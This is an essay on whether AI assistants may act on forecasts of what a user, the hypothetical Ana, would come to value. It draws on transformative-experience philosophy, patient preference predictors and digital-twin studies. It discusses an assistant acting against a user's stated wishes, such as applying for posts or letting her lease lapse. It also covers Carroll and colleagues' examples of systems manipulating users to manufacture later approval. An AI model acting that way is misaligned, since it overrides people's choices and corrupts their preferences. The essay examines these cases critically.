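# Acting on AI forecasts of what a person would come to value

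## What the forecast is about and what authority could mean

A preference forecast is a prediction of what a person would value or choose at a later time, or after a given experience. People often make such forecasts about each other, as when parents tell teenagers that they will be grateful one day. AI assistants can make them too, from past conversations and data about people in similar situations, and some assistants can also act for their users by sending mail or making bookings. This raises a problem for AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act in accordance with human wishes and values. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), much of the field's literature still aims to match a system's behaviour to people's preferences as they are, and leaves open how those preferences change. A forecast that someone would come to prize a life she does not now want concerns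 such a change, and it is unclear what the forecast entitles an assistant to do.

Ana is a hypothetical example used throughout. She is 34 and asks her AI assistant to plan her coming year, on the condition that she keeps her job and stays in her city. The assistant can read her mail and submit applications in her name. It forecasts that a two-year aid post abroad would change her, and that she would then value that life more than her present one. Ana has never asked about aid work, and when she tries to picture the post, she imagines little beyond heat and paperwork.

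### Preferences and transformative experiences

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a person's comparative evaluation, such as Ana preferring X to Y. This differs from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y, so the assistant's forecast doesn't imply that aid work is the better life, or that Ana will be happy. People's preferences reflect their commitments and concern for others as well as their own welfare, so Ana might come back exhausted and still rank those two years above everything before them.

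The forecast is also conditional on Ana taking the post. She prefers home now, but after two years abroad she would prefer the post. If she spends those two years at home instead, she will, as far as anyone knows, still prefer home. Since she would later approve of either choice, she cannot decide between them on the basis of later approval alone.

The forecast is hard to handle because the post would probably be a transformative experience. The philosopher L. A. Paul gave this idea its current form in a 2014 book. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something they could not have known without it. The example in Crockett (2026), in *Transformative Experience*, is a first taste of durian. Other people's reports that the fruit smells of dead rats do not convey what it is like to eat it, or whether you will enjoy it. An experience is personally transformative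 if it changes a person's core values, as becoming a parent often does. Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both, but a looser usage that covers either is more useful for thinking about forecasts.

Crockett lists moving to a new country among the standard examples of transformative experience, and Ana's post would plausibly transform her in both ways. She cannot picture the life, and she would come out of it with different priorities. Paul argues from the first of these that Ana cannot know the value of that life beforehand, which would be a problem for any assistant that claims to forecast it. The change need not be sudden. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, love is the example of a transformation that happens in small steps, none of which seems momentous at the time. Aid work could change Ana in the same way,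 without her deciding on any particular day to want something else.

### Three predictions that sound alike

"You would want this" can mean several things, and an assistant that runs them together will claim more than it knows.

A forecast of what Ana would value can mean that she wants something now and has not said so. Suppose her sister visits every August, and Ana wants that week free but forgot to mention it. The assistant works this out from last year's calendar. Filling in unspoken wishes like this is ordinary competent help. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes an agent that does what I instruct from one that does what I intend, and reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that nobody wants extremely literal obedience.

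It can also mean that Ana, with her current values, would want something if she knew more. Philosophers call the refined version of this her ideally considered preferences, meaning what she would prefer after careful, calm deliberation with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. Richard Jeffrey's 1977 model of preference change makes this idea precise. In the model, an option's utility is the average of the values a person assigns to its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable she thinks each is. New information changes the probabilities but not the values.

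Suppose Ana values staying at 60, going to a safe post at 70 and going to a dangerous one at 10, and thinks safety and danger equally likely. Going is then worth 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40, so she stays. If she learns that the post is safe, going is worth 70, so she goes. Her preference has changed, though she values each outcome as she did before.

Now suppose that Ana gives even a safe post only 50. No fact about its safety will raise it past 60. She would prefer going only if her values changed, for example to 85 for the post and 40 for her old life, and the assistant forecasts that two years abroad would change them. This is a prediction about what Ana would want after her values had changed, and from here on only its authority is in question. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this genuine value change. They accept that an assistant might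 aim at a person's informed preferences when the change is in her knowledge or reasoning. When the change comes from drift, an act of will or transformation, they argue, the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones, so the assistant can't justify aiming at them by appealing to better information.

That seems right about the central cases, but learning new facts and changing one's values are harder to separate than the arithmetic suggests. Someone who has done aid work knows things about it that no briefing could have taught her, so part of what looks like a change of values may be new information. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker took this idea further in 1977, explaining addiction, habit and fashion by changes in information, prices and income, with underlying preferences held fixed. If every change of preference were of this sort, the assistant could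 say that Ana already wants the post and merely lacks the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences casts doubt on so general a claim, because models in which only beliefs change work under fairly strong constraints. It is also hard to believe that new parents' preferences change only because they have learned what children are like.

Ana's response is a rough practical check on what the assistant has forecast. If she says yes as soon as it asks, it has identified an unspoken wish. If she says yes only after learning the facts, it has identified an informed preference. If she hears and believes all of it, including the forecast, and still wants to stay, the assistant is predicting a change in her values, and it would mislead her by calling this what she "really" wants.

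### Evidence, reason and licence

The authority of a forecast is whatever the forecast entitles someone to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) contrasts theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, with practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. A doctor's diagnosis is the standard example of theoretical authority. The entry also treats being justified in issuing and enforcing directives as a separate status, which a government could have even if nobody had a duty to obey it. The same distinctions apply in Ana's case, although an assistant is not a government.

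The weakest authority the forecast could have is that of evidence, which bears only on what Ana believes. If the assistant has been right about people like her before, she should think it more likely that she will come to value the post.

The forecast can also be a reason that Ana weighs in making her own choice. She might care about the woman she would become in roughly the way she cares about her seventy-year-old self when she pays into a pension, or she might give that woman's opinion very little weight. A forecast differs from an order because Ana decides how much it counts. On Joseph Raz's influential account, a legitimate authority's directive replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them, and it binds because of who issued it. A forecast does neither, so if Ana asks why she should go, the answer would have to be something about the life she would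 find there, not the fact that the assistant predicted it.

A much stronger claim is that the assistant may act on the forecast without Ana's present wish, or against it. It might act without her wish by submitting an application she has not heard about, or against it by letting her lease lapse after she has said she is staying.

Suppose Ana accepts the forecast entirely. "You're probably right that I'd love it," she tells the assistant, "and I don't want to go." She has not contradicted herself. She may have a father to look after, or want to finish what she has started at work, or just not care to become that person. She has accepted the forecast as evidence and considered it as a reason to go, but the assistant still has no permission to act on it. To establish that permission, someone would have to show that Ana's later values outweigh her present ones, and also that the assistant, rather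 than Ana, may act on that result. A forecast that is right 99 times in 100 is better evidence about Ana's future than one that is right 60 times in 100, but the added accuracy supports neither claim.

People do make decisions for others based on forecasts like this. Parents of deaf children, for example, have to decide about cochlear implants, ideally before the child is three, and either choice shapes who the child becomes. But somebody has to make that choice for the child, who can't, and parents have a recognised role in making it, whereas Ana can choose for herself. The philosopher Akhlaghi, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on transformative experience, defends a "moral duty not to interfere with the autonomous self-making of others" when they choose a transformative experience to discover who they will become. Ana is declining such an experience, so his argument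 doesn't cover her as it stands, but it extends to her fairly naturally if deciding who not to become is also a way of making oneself.

Ana could tell the assistant to apply for anything it thinks she would come to value. Its permission to act would then come from her instruction, and the forecast would only guide how it used that permission.

### Why neither easy answer works

An assistant can block Ana's growth if it follows the simple rule of doing what she wants now and ignoring what she might want later, although the rule is respectful and hard to abuse. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) models one way this could happen. Each simulated user has values V, and each user's assistant keeps a record M of those values. At every step, the record moves a fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values, while the assistant's influence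 shifts the user's values by α(M − V), back towards the record. Suppose something in Ana's life moves her values from 0 to 1 on some scale while the record is still at 0. If α is 0.5, the assistant's influence in the next step shifts her values by 0.5 × (0 − 1) = −0.5, half of the way back. In the simulations, stronger anchoring to the record consistently lowered the population's utility.

This result assumes that the social environment moves in a good direction, because utility in the model means closeness to whatever values that environment currently rewards. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that anchoring might protect people when norms shift for the worse. The drag comes from a record that lags behind the user, so an assistant that kept up with Ana's wishes almost perfectly would hardly pull her back.

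Obedience could still keep Ana's preferences from changing. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of its user, Charlie. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot can be expected to encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Carroll and colleagues call the general effect "reward lock-in". Ana's case is milder. Her year would be planned expertly around her job and her city, with no room for anything unfamiliar. Friends or boredom may still change her, so the objection shows that obedience itself affects what a person comes to want, but not that it always stunts people.

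The opposite rule has the assistant serve the wishes it predicts. This comes close to the "as judged by themselves" test from the literature on nudging, under which an intervention is acceptable if the people affected judge afterwards that it left them better off. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health produces more satisfaction than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and approving of the result, which would have horrified her at the outset.

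A third example quantifies the incentive. A system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, but it converts him, and every later exposure scores +100 by his new ones. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as he has them, converting him gives a positive total from the third exposure onwards. If it scores every exposure by his final preferences, the total is positive from the first. Carroll and colleagues call this second way of scoring a carte blanche for influence, since the system can produce the approval it later counts in its favour.

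Ana's assistant would be in the same position if her later approval were enough. She could surely come to approve of lives other than aid work, such as joining a religious order or living a smaller life in which she had learned to expect less. A rule that treats later approval as enough favours whichever change most reliably ends in contentment. Contentment can also be a poor sign that things have gone well. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, drawing on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, people's preferences adapt to what is available to them, even in oppressive and addictive surroundings.

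Comparing a person's preferences before and after a change also isn't enough to tell whether the change was good. Carroll and colleagues point out that, with a different story, the same mathematics as in Bob's case can describe influence that looks desirable. Ana could join an aid agency or a sect reluctantly and, in either case, be grateful two years later. If sending her to the aid agency is more defensible, the reason must be something the forecast leaves out, such as how the change came about or whether she could still have left.

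## Whether the value of an unlived experience can be forecast

Ana could accept that she would come to prefer the aid post and still not know how to use that prediction, because deciding takes more than a predicted ranking. On the standard account, expected utility theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, which is the same probability-weighted average as in Jeffrey's model. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) uses this theory to judge where AI can help a person choose. He allows some approximation and mistaken belief, since nobody could avoid them entirely.

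For Ana to use a forecast in this way, it has to start with the possible outcomes. The post might go well, it might turn out to be mostly paperwork, or she might come home ill after four months. The forecast has to give the probability of each, which an aid agency's staff records could help estimate. It also has to estimate how much Ana would value each outcome once she had lived through it, and how her other values would change along the way. If the assistant tells her that she would love the work, but not that she would stop caring about the career she has spent ten years on, it has left out something she would want to weigh now. The philosophical dispute is about forecasting these values, since outcomes and probabilities are matters of ordinary forecasting.

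### Paul's argument that the value is out of reach

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book, Paul (2014) imagines that you have a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it and love it. They say their lives have a meaning they never had before, but that they can't really explain this to a mere human. You cannot know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one, so you cannot compare that life with your own. Your friends' enthusiasm is also hard to use as a guide, because they now have the preferences of vampires.

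Paul's *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015) applies the same reasoning to a real choice, whether to have a first child. The argument has four steps:

1. A person making this choice in the usual way wants to base it on what having a child would be like for her.
2. She cannot know what it would be like, because only having a child teaches her that.
3. How much she would value the experience depends on what it is like, so she has no rational way to put a value on it, even roughly.
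4. Without that value she cannot work out the expected value of having a child, or compare it with the expected value of remaining childless.

A thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson supports the second step. Mary is a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour. When she walks out and sees something red, she learns what seeing red is like. Paul adds that, before leaving, Mary also can't tell how seeing red will affect her. It might delight or terrify her. Similarly, a prospective parent doesn't know whether she will feel elation or despair when her child is born, or whether she will care less about her job afterwards.

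Paul argues that even if a person correctly guesses the value of an experience she hasn't had, a decision based on that guess is no more rational than one based on an unfounded belief that a plane will crash. *Reply to Symposiasts* (Paul 2019) describes the person's model of the decision as having a hole where the value of the experience would normally go.

Decision theorists have rules for choosing when probabilities are unknown, but these rules still require the chooser to assign values to the outcomes. The maximin rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and the maximax rule picks the option whose best outcome is best. A diner choosing between a plain steak and an unusual seafood dish can apply either rule because she has eaten good and bad seafood before, but someone who has never tasted Vegemite or anything like it can't use them to decide whether to try it. Paul considers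 labelling the possible outcomes "delicious" and "disgusting", but replies that the person still wouldn't know how intense the delight or disgust would be.

The argument counts against refusing as much as against accepting. Ana imagines heat and paperwork, but by Paul's standard this gives her no better reason to stay than a recruitment brochure would give her to go. Paul sets moral considerations aside, so the argument doesn't apply if Ana stays because her father needs her.

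### Choosing to discover who one would become

*Becoming a Vampire* proposes basing such choices instead on whether the person wants to discover who she will become. Ana can tell today whether she wants to learn and change in this way, without estimating how good life abroad would be. She can rationally go if she wants to find out who she would be after two years of aid work, or stay if she would rather not.

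On this proposal, Ana most needs the assistant to forecast how deeply the post is likely to change her. Its estimate of how much she would like the post is no longer relevant to her decision.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy records two objections to this proposal. The first is that many transformative choices involve other people, and wanting to discover oneself seems a poor reason to have a child, who will have needs of its own. Paul could answer that this is a moral complaint, which applies equally to choosing out of self-interest. The second objection seems harder to answer, because the proposal may not be able to guide a choice between two transformative options. If Ana were torn between aid work and a religious order, both would show her a new self, and a general taste for discovery would give her no reason to choose one over the other. The philosopher Agnes Callard makes this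 criticism and prefers to explain such choices by aspiration. Someone who wants to become a wine connoisseur begins with only a dim idea of what there is to appreciate, but that idea can already give her a reason to start learning. Ana has no such aspiration towards aid work, so Callard's account would not yet give her a reason to go.

A year in solitary confinement would probably reveal a new self to most people, but they would refuse it without hesitation, presumably because they already have a fair idea that it would be terrible. If so, people estimate an experience's value even when they are supposed to be choosing on the basis of discovery, and they can make this estimate without having been in prison.

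### Learning the value from other people

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) give roughly this reply in *Expecting the Unexpected*. They accept that nobody can fully know beforehand what a transformative experience is like, but deny that this prevents anyone from estimating its value. Their main example is a fairground attraction called the Mystery Closet. Customers step inside and have an experience so rare that almost none of them can have had it before. Entry is free, and all of the thousands who have gone in say they greatly valued the experience. Mary, who is deciding whether to enter, has no idea what happens in the closet, but it would plainly be rational for her to go in.

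Such estimates can come from watching behaviour as well as from testimony. People can tell that a dog racing around a beach is having a good time, though they don't know what it is like to be a dog. Similar past experiences also help. If Mary has hated every intensely salty and savoury food she has tried, and hears that Vegemite is one, she can expect to hate it. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves watching children develop has some grounds for thinking he would value being a parent. Ana could ask returned aid workers, check how many of them sign up for a second post, and recall how she felt during any volunteering she has done at home.

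Sharadin (2015) likewise argues that reasonable expectations are enough to make the ordinary way of deciding rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his argument, parenthood reliably brings shortages of sleep and money, and plenty of childless people know what those are like. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* argues that some versions of Paul's argument may use the phrase "knowing what it is like" in two senses, because such knowledge comes in degrees. A person can lack full knowledge of what an experience is like and still know enough to judge its value.

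The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested that helping to raise a much younger sibling could teach someone about parenthood. Paul replied that the transformation might then have happened earlier, with the sibling. On this view, whether an experience is transformative depends on the person's history. Paul's argument may therefore apply to fewer people than it seems to, and an assistant would need a lot of information about Ana's past to tell whether it applies to her.

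The two sides disagree most clearly about statistics. Paul imagines Anne, who has always thought that having a child would make her miserable. Anne learns that parents generally do better by their own standards than childless people, and has a child for that reason alone. (The actual surveys, which Paul calls mixed, lean the other way.) Paul finds Anne's reasoning bizarre because it ignores her own feelings. Dougherty and colleagues see nothing odd in it. On their view, Anne believed that parenthood would frustrate her preferences, received evidence that it would satisfy them, and changed her mind. They seem to be right at least about this, because taking other people's word about what would satisfy you is a way of consulting your preferences, provided that the evidence bears on them.

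That proviso is harder to meet outside the fairground. The closet's customers all agree, but people who have had children or worked in disaster zones do not. Dougherty and colleagues point out that disagreement alone is no obstacle. If half of all people enjoy durian and half find it slightly nauseating, Mary can assign a probability of 0.5 to each reaction, and decision theory can handle that kind of uncertainty. They concede that real evidence is usually much messier. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and nobody can say with confidence how likely the next object is to be toothpaste. They see this as an old problem about thin evidence that isn't specific to transformative experience, and they may well be right, but Ana's evidence is still thin.

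Plentiful evidence could also mislead Ana. In an argument reported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Moss supposes that half of all women describe childbirth as miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who might decline one can't claim to know that her own chance of describing it that way is one half. Similarly, suppose 80% of returned aid workers say they now prefer that life. Presumably nearly all of them wanted to go, but Ana would be going because software suggested it. She doesn't know whether the 80% applies to people who go for that reason.

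### What AI could add, and the missing common scale

AI is good at sorting people into finer groups. An assistant could read thousands of accounts by returned aid workers and give more weight to those whose writers resembled Ana before they left. In assessing this proposal, Villiger generously assumes that the AI has no biases and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist, and that its user can judge roughly how accurate those conclusions are. He objects that much of the data needed for a value forecast does not exist.

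He compares forecasting the value of an aid post with predicting whether a prisoner will reoffend. An algorithm learns to predict reoffending from records of what past prisoners were like and whether they reoffended. Its output is a probability, which means the same thing to every reader. A forecast of the aid post's value would have to be a utility, which has meaning only on the scale of the person it describes.

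Suppose that Marta, a returned aid worker, and Ana value three things as follows.

| | Marta's scale | Ana's scale |
|---|---|---|
| A year out of work | 15 | 20 |
| A year in a good job at home | 35 | 60 |
| A year in the aid post | 50 | unknown |

Marta's 50 for the post can't be compared with the 60 Ana gives her job, because utilities form an interval scale, like temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit, and its zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Doubling all of Marta's numbers and adding 100 gives 130, 170 and 200, which describe the same preferences.

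To translate between the two scales, someone would have to know that each of two experiences matters as much to Marta as to Ana. If a year out of work is as bad for both women, and a year in a good job is as good, then a value on Ana's scale is twice the value on Marta's, minus 10. The post is then worth 2 × 50 − 10 = 90 on Ana's scale. If only the good job is known to match, the post must be worth more than 60 on that scale to someone with Marta's preferences, but how much more depends on the size of Marta's units. It is worth 75 if one of her points equals one of Ana's, and 90 if it equals two.

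The difference can change whether Ana should go. Suppose there is a 30% chance that she would lose the post early and spend the year out of work. On the first assumption, going is worth 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 20 = 58.5, less than the 60 she gets by staying. On the second, it is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69, so she should go.

Villiger, who credits the point to the philosopher Yoaav Isaacs, calls these shared reference points "utility value anchors" and says they don't seem to exist. Marta and Ana can both call unemployment dreadful, but that doesn't show that it is equally dreadful for both of them.

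Ratings in words avoid the calculation but have other problems. A system could learn that people similar to Ana tend to rate aid work 6 out of 7, where 7 means "extremely liked". But the difference between 5 and 6 may not equal the difference between 6 and 7, and those people may not use the words as Ana does. People also value experiences for reasons other than how much they like them. Ana might dislike much of the work and still consider those two years the best thing she had done.

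The remaining approach is to skip values and predict preferences from what people choose, as a streaming service does with films. Villiger thinks this is pointless for transformative choices. People who are about to choose don't know which option would be best for them, so their choices can't reveal it. He adds that preferences are harder to predict when the options are less alike. Ranking two films is easier than ranking a film against cleaning the bathroom, and a career at home and a post abroad have even less in common.

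His objection works against data on choices made beforehand, but it is weaker against the reports of people who have lived both lives. When Marta says that she prefers the post to her old job, she is ranking both on her own scale, so nobody has to compare her 50 with Ana's 60. If eight out of ten people who resembled Ana say the same, that is some evidence that Ana would too. The lack of anchors is therefore less of a problem for the ranking that Ana's assistant forecast than for an expected value. But a count of rankings doesn't show how strong each preference is. Eight people might slightly prefer the new life while the other two bitterly regret it, and Ana would want to know that before she gave up her lease.

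### Villiger's dilemma

Predicting from Ana's own data might avoid other people's scales altogether. Bioethicists have proposed something similar for patients who can no longer speak for themselves. A preference predictor uses the choices of similar people to estimate what such a patient would choose, and a personalised version would also use the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media. If it can predict what a patient values, perhaps it could do the same for Ana.

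Villiger replies that personal data cannot predict anything without a generalisation. Suppose a system's data show that a woman watches many baby videos. To predict that she would value being a parent, the system also needs a rule such as "the more baby videos people watch, the more they value parenthood". That rule comes from other people, and her own data only place her in a narrower group of them.

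Some generalisations do come from the person's own past. Someone who has always picked vanilla ice cream over strawberry will probably do so again. But Ana has never made a choice like this one, so she has no similar choices to generalise from. There may still be a looser pattern, such as that whenever she has written warmly about an option in advance, she has ended up valuing it. But that pattern is about her past enthusiasms, not aid work, and Villiger asks why her warm words should indicate the value of something she can't yet assess.

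The dilemma is that Ana hasn't yet formed her own valuation of this experience, so a forecast must rest either on what other people came to value in it or on what she has valued in different ones. Villiger also asks how she should decide if these two sources conflict.

Villiger is right about where the evidence comes from, but it is less clear that this makes it bad evidence. Predictions about anything new have to rely on other cases. Villiger allows someone who has never eaten shellfish to put the risk of an allergic reaction at roughly 3%, a number based entirely on other people's reactions. He also accepts that a good film recommendation narrows down how much a viewer can expect to enjoy a film she hasn't seen. When two sources of evidence conflict, a forecaster can check which has done better in the past, for instance by testing both on people who have since gone abroad and come back.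 The dilemma doesn't show how well preference predictors do on such tests, which is an empirical question.

Villiger anticipates the reply that it doesn't matter whose values a prediction is based on as long as it is accurate. He grants the accuracy for the sake of argument, so his case depends on what an accurate prediction would still lack.

### Two kinds of alienation

Suppose the assistant could correctly tell Ana that after two years abroad she would value the post at 90 and her old life at 40. Villiger uses Paul's distinction between epistemic and metaphysical alienation to explain what would still be wrong with deciding on those numbers. Epistemic alienation is a person's separation from the values that guide her decision, as when Ana can't connect the 90 with anything she cares about now. Metaphysical alienation is her separation from the person she would become. Ana's future self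 would have priorities that Ana doesn't share, and knowing what they are wouldn't let Ana see the world as that self would.

Epistemic alienation seems to be the lesser problem. Dougherty and colleagues say that thinking about a decision can be "first-personal" in two ways. A person can imagine having the experience, or she can aim at satisfying her own desires. Testimony can't replace the imagining, but someone who relies on it can still aim at what she wants. People do this when they agree to an operation because former patients say that the recovery is bearable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Paul holds that an authentic choice requires the person to give the experience its value herself, rather than borrow that value from others. That may be an ideal way to choose one's life, but it is a very demanding condition on rational choice, since it would also count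 against Mary's visit to the closet.

The metaphysical kind is more troubling, and the Mystery Closet helps less with it. Customers come out of the closet with the same values they took in, so they also approve by Mary's standards. Becoming a vampire, however, changes a person's values. In a passage from Paul's book that Dougherty and colleagues quote, a vegetarian neighbour who practised Buddhism is bitten against her will, and now says that she too loves being a vampire. Her report is good evidence that people who become vampires approve of it afterwards, but not that becoming one would satisfy the preferences a human has now.

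The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, is that a person can forecast the change in her values too. If 95% of new parents came to wish they were childless again, a prospective parent could put her own chance of wishing it at 95% and include that in her calculation. This is sensible as prediction, but the calculation also has to combine the values of her earlier and later selves, which requires a common scale. Comparing Ana's values now with her values in two years therefore raises the same problem as comparing Marta's values with Ana's, and the Encyclopedia leaves open whether anyone has solved it. Paul objects that the method also treats a person's future self as if she were somebody else. As Villiger says, how much weight the later self should get is a normative question that no AI can settle by predicting. He also doubts that talking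 to a simulation of one's changed self would reduce the alienation more than talking to a real person who had been through the change.

A forecast can therefore be good evidence of what Ana would come to prefer without giving her any idea of what the life is like. The closet shows this is possible, and Villiger's dilemma doesn't rule it out. The evidence is better when the reports agree, come from people who were like Ana and went for similar reasons, and cover those who gave up early as well as those who stayed.

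Villiger concludes that if the values of a person's options don't settle her choice without AI, adding AI doesn't settle it either. His claim is about whether Ana can choose rationally, and he doesn't discuss whether an assistant may act for her. Even if she can't choose rationally, it doesn't follow that she loses nothing by letting the assistant choose. If Villiger is right, the assistant is missing the same value that Ana is missing, so it has no better answer to act on. If Dougherty and colleagues are right, other people's reports can guide a rational choice, but Ana can use them herself once the assistant has told her about them. And if the choice depends, as Paul proposes, on whether Ana wants to find out who she would become, the assistant would have to ask her.

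## How accurate preference forecasts are

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, someone else has to decide about her treatment. Under the substituted judgment standard, that person tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 studies in *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (2006) and found that relatives and other surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time. Bioethicists hope that preference predictors will be more accurate. Like Ana's assistant, these tools make forecasts about one particular person.

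### Predictors for patients who cannot answer

Annette Rid and David Wendler designed the Patient Preference Predictor, or P3, to work from population data. They would survey many people about hypothetical treatments and look for correlations between their answers and demographic facts. Suppose 70% of widows over 80 say they would refuse a ventilator after a severe stroke. The P3 would then give a patient of that description a 70% chance of refusing, regardless of what she had said about ventilators.

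Critics objected that such a prediction ignores the patient's own values. Rid and Wendler have since joined Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues in defending a Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). The P4 is a large language model that has been fine-tuned, or trained further, on the patient's own data, which changes how likely it is to produce each possible next word. When a doctor asks whether the patient would want dialysis, the model generates the answer that best fits the patterns it learned from the patient's writing and the rest of its training data.

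The evidence on accuracy is still thin. Earp and colleagues had not completed or formally tested a detailed prototype when they wrote. They cite a similar system that other researchers built with somewhat different methods, which reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%. Its developers say this is on par with or better than typical human surrogates, and it is less than three points above the 68% from the 2006 review. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, a project page from the P4 team, reports 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype. A study from August 2026 reports 81.7% accuracy for a predictor trained on medical dilemmas, but it had only 12 pairs of patients and surrogates, so one or two unusual people could move the result by several points.

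In *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, Marchegiani (2026) argues that a P4 fails whatever messages the patient has left. If they contain a clear statement about life support, her family can read it, and fine-tuning only removes the information about when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If they contain nothing relevant, the model still produces a fluent answer in her style, filling the gap with patterns from other people's text. In Marchegiani's example, it might have learned that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to decline life support. Even if the resulting prediction were correct, it would rely on the same sort of correlation as the P3, and her family couldn't tell that it did. Marchegiani would rather build a search tool that finds the patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with their date and source.

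Earp and colleagues cite another critic, Sharadin, who points out that irrelevant features of a prompt, such as its politeness, can substantially change a model's output. Even a very accurate P4 could cause problems, according to Bioethics Today's *Ethical Complexities in Utilizing Artificial Intelligence for Surrogate Decision Making*, because doctors and relatives might be morally or even legally obliged to follow it and so lose the freedom to consider the patient's best interests.

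Earp and colleagues accept that current models have many of these technical weaknesses, but add that people are sensitive to wording too. They argue that no method can be fully validated for patients who can't answer, so it makes sense to compare methods on people who can. Researchers would give competent volunteers hypothetical medical scenarios, record their choices, and see whether relatives or the P4 predicted those choices better.

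This seems to be the right reply to the first half of Marchegiani's dilemma. She counts a patient's reflections on risk or religion as relevant data, so for some patients the relevant data will include a lot about independence and nothing about ventilators. Their families can read those passages but still have to infer a decision from them, and only a test can show whether relatives or a model do this better. The second half, which describes Ana's case, is harder to answer. Ana has never written about aid work, so a fine-tuned model would give an answer even though a search tool would find nothing.

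Even an accurate P4 would predict only what a patient would have chosen before she lost capacity. Earp and colleagues list recovery as a difficulty for testing these predictions, because a patient who recovers from a serious illness may have been transformed by it and no longer answer as her earlier self would have. Ana's assistant, by contrast, forecasts the answer she would give after she has changed.

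### Digital twins of living people

A digital twin is a language model set up to answer questions as a particular person would. Researchers can usually check its accuracy by asking that person the same questions.

Studies of AI "twins", models meant to answer as a particular person would, mostly use two measures. The first, accuracy, is often based on how close the twin's answer is to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answers 5 is off by one step out of a possible six, and scores 0.833. The second, correlation across people, shows whether the twins reproduce the differences between people, such as whether the twin of someone keen on a job is keener than the twin of someone indifferent to it. A model that gives everybody the typical answer can have high accuracy without capturing any of these differences.

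*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest test so far, with 19 preregistered studies, 164 outcomes and 1,784 people. An AI model received each person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions and predicted their responses in new studies, on subjects from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. Its average accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for the same model with no personal information, and 0.629 for random answers. The hundreds of personal answers therefore made no detectable difference to accuracy. They raised the average correlation from 0.145 to 0.197, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between people.

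Other twins have been much more accurate. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 members of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a survey that has run for 41 years, and predicted their answers to 183 questions withheld from the model. Across 60 combinations of model and method, the highest correlation was 0.590 and the highest accuracy was 78.8%. Because these are the best results, they somewhat overstate the twins' accuracy. Part of the gap may also be because the questions came from the same panel as the data used to build the twins, while Peng and colleagues used new material. An aid post is new material for Ana, so the lower correlation from Peng and colleagues is probably the better guide to her case.

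For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues used an AI interviewer to interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A 2026 revision, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, reports how often each participant's AI "twin" picks the same answer as the participant on the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes. Guessing the sample's most common answer for everyone is right 59.3% of the time. Twins given only demographic facts reach 60.4%, and those also given the interviews and other survey answers reach 72.8%. People who retake the survey two weeks later repeat 79.5% of their answers, so the twins given the most information come fairly close to the practical limit.

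Peng and colleagues explain that the 85% reported in an earlier version of the study is the twins' accuracy divided by people's own consistency. This has caused some confusion in the debate about patients, where Earp and colleagues cite the 85% as the accuracy itself, and Marchegiani likewise describes the twins as right 84% of the time. In the revised study, twins built from interviews alone match 69.4% of answers.

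Park and colleagues also had participants play economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Adding interviews and surveys did not improve the predictions. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic facts alone, compared with 0.21 when people played again themselves. A twin built from what Ana says about generosity may still be poor at predicting what she does when she has to give up money.

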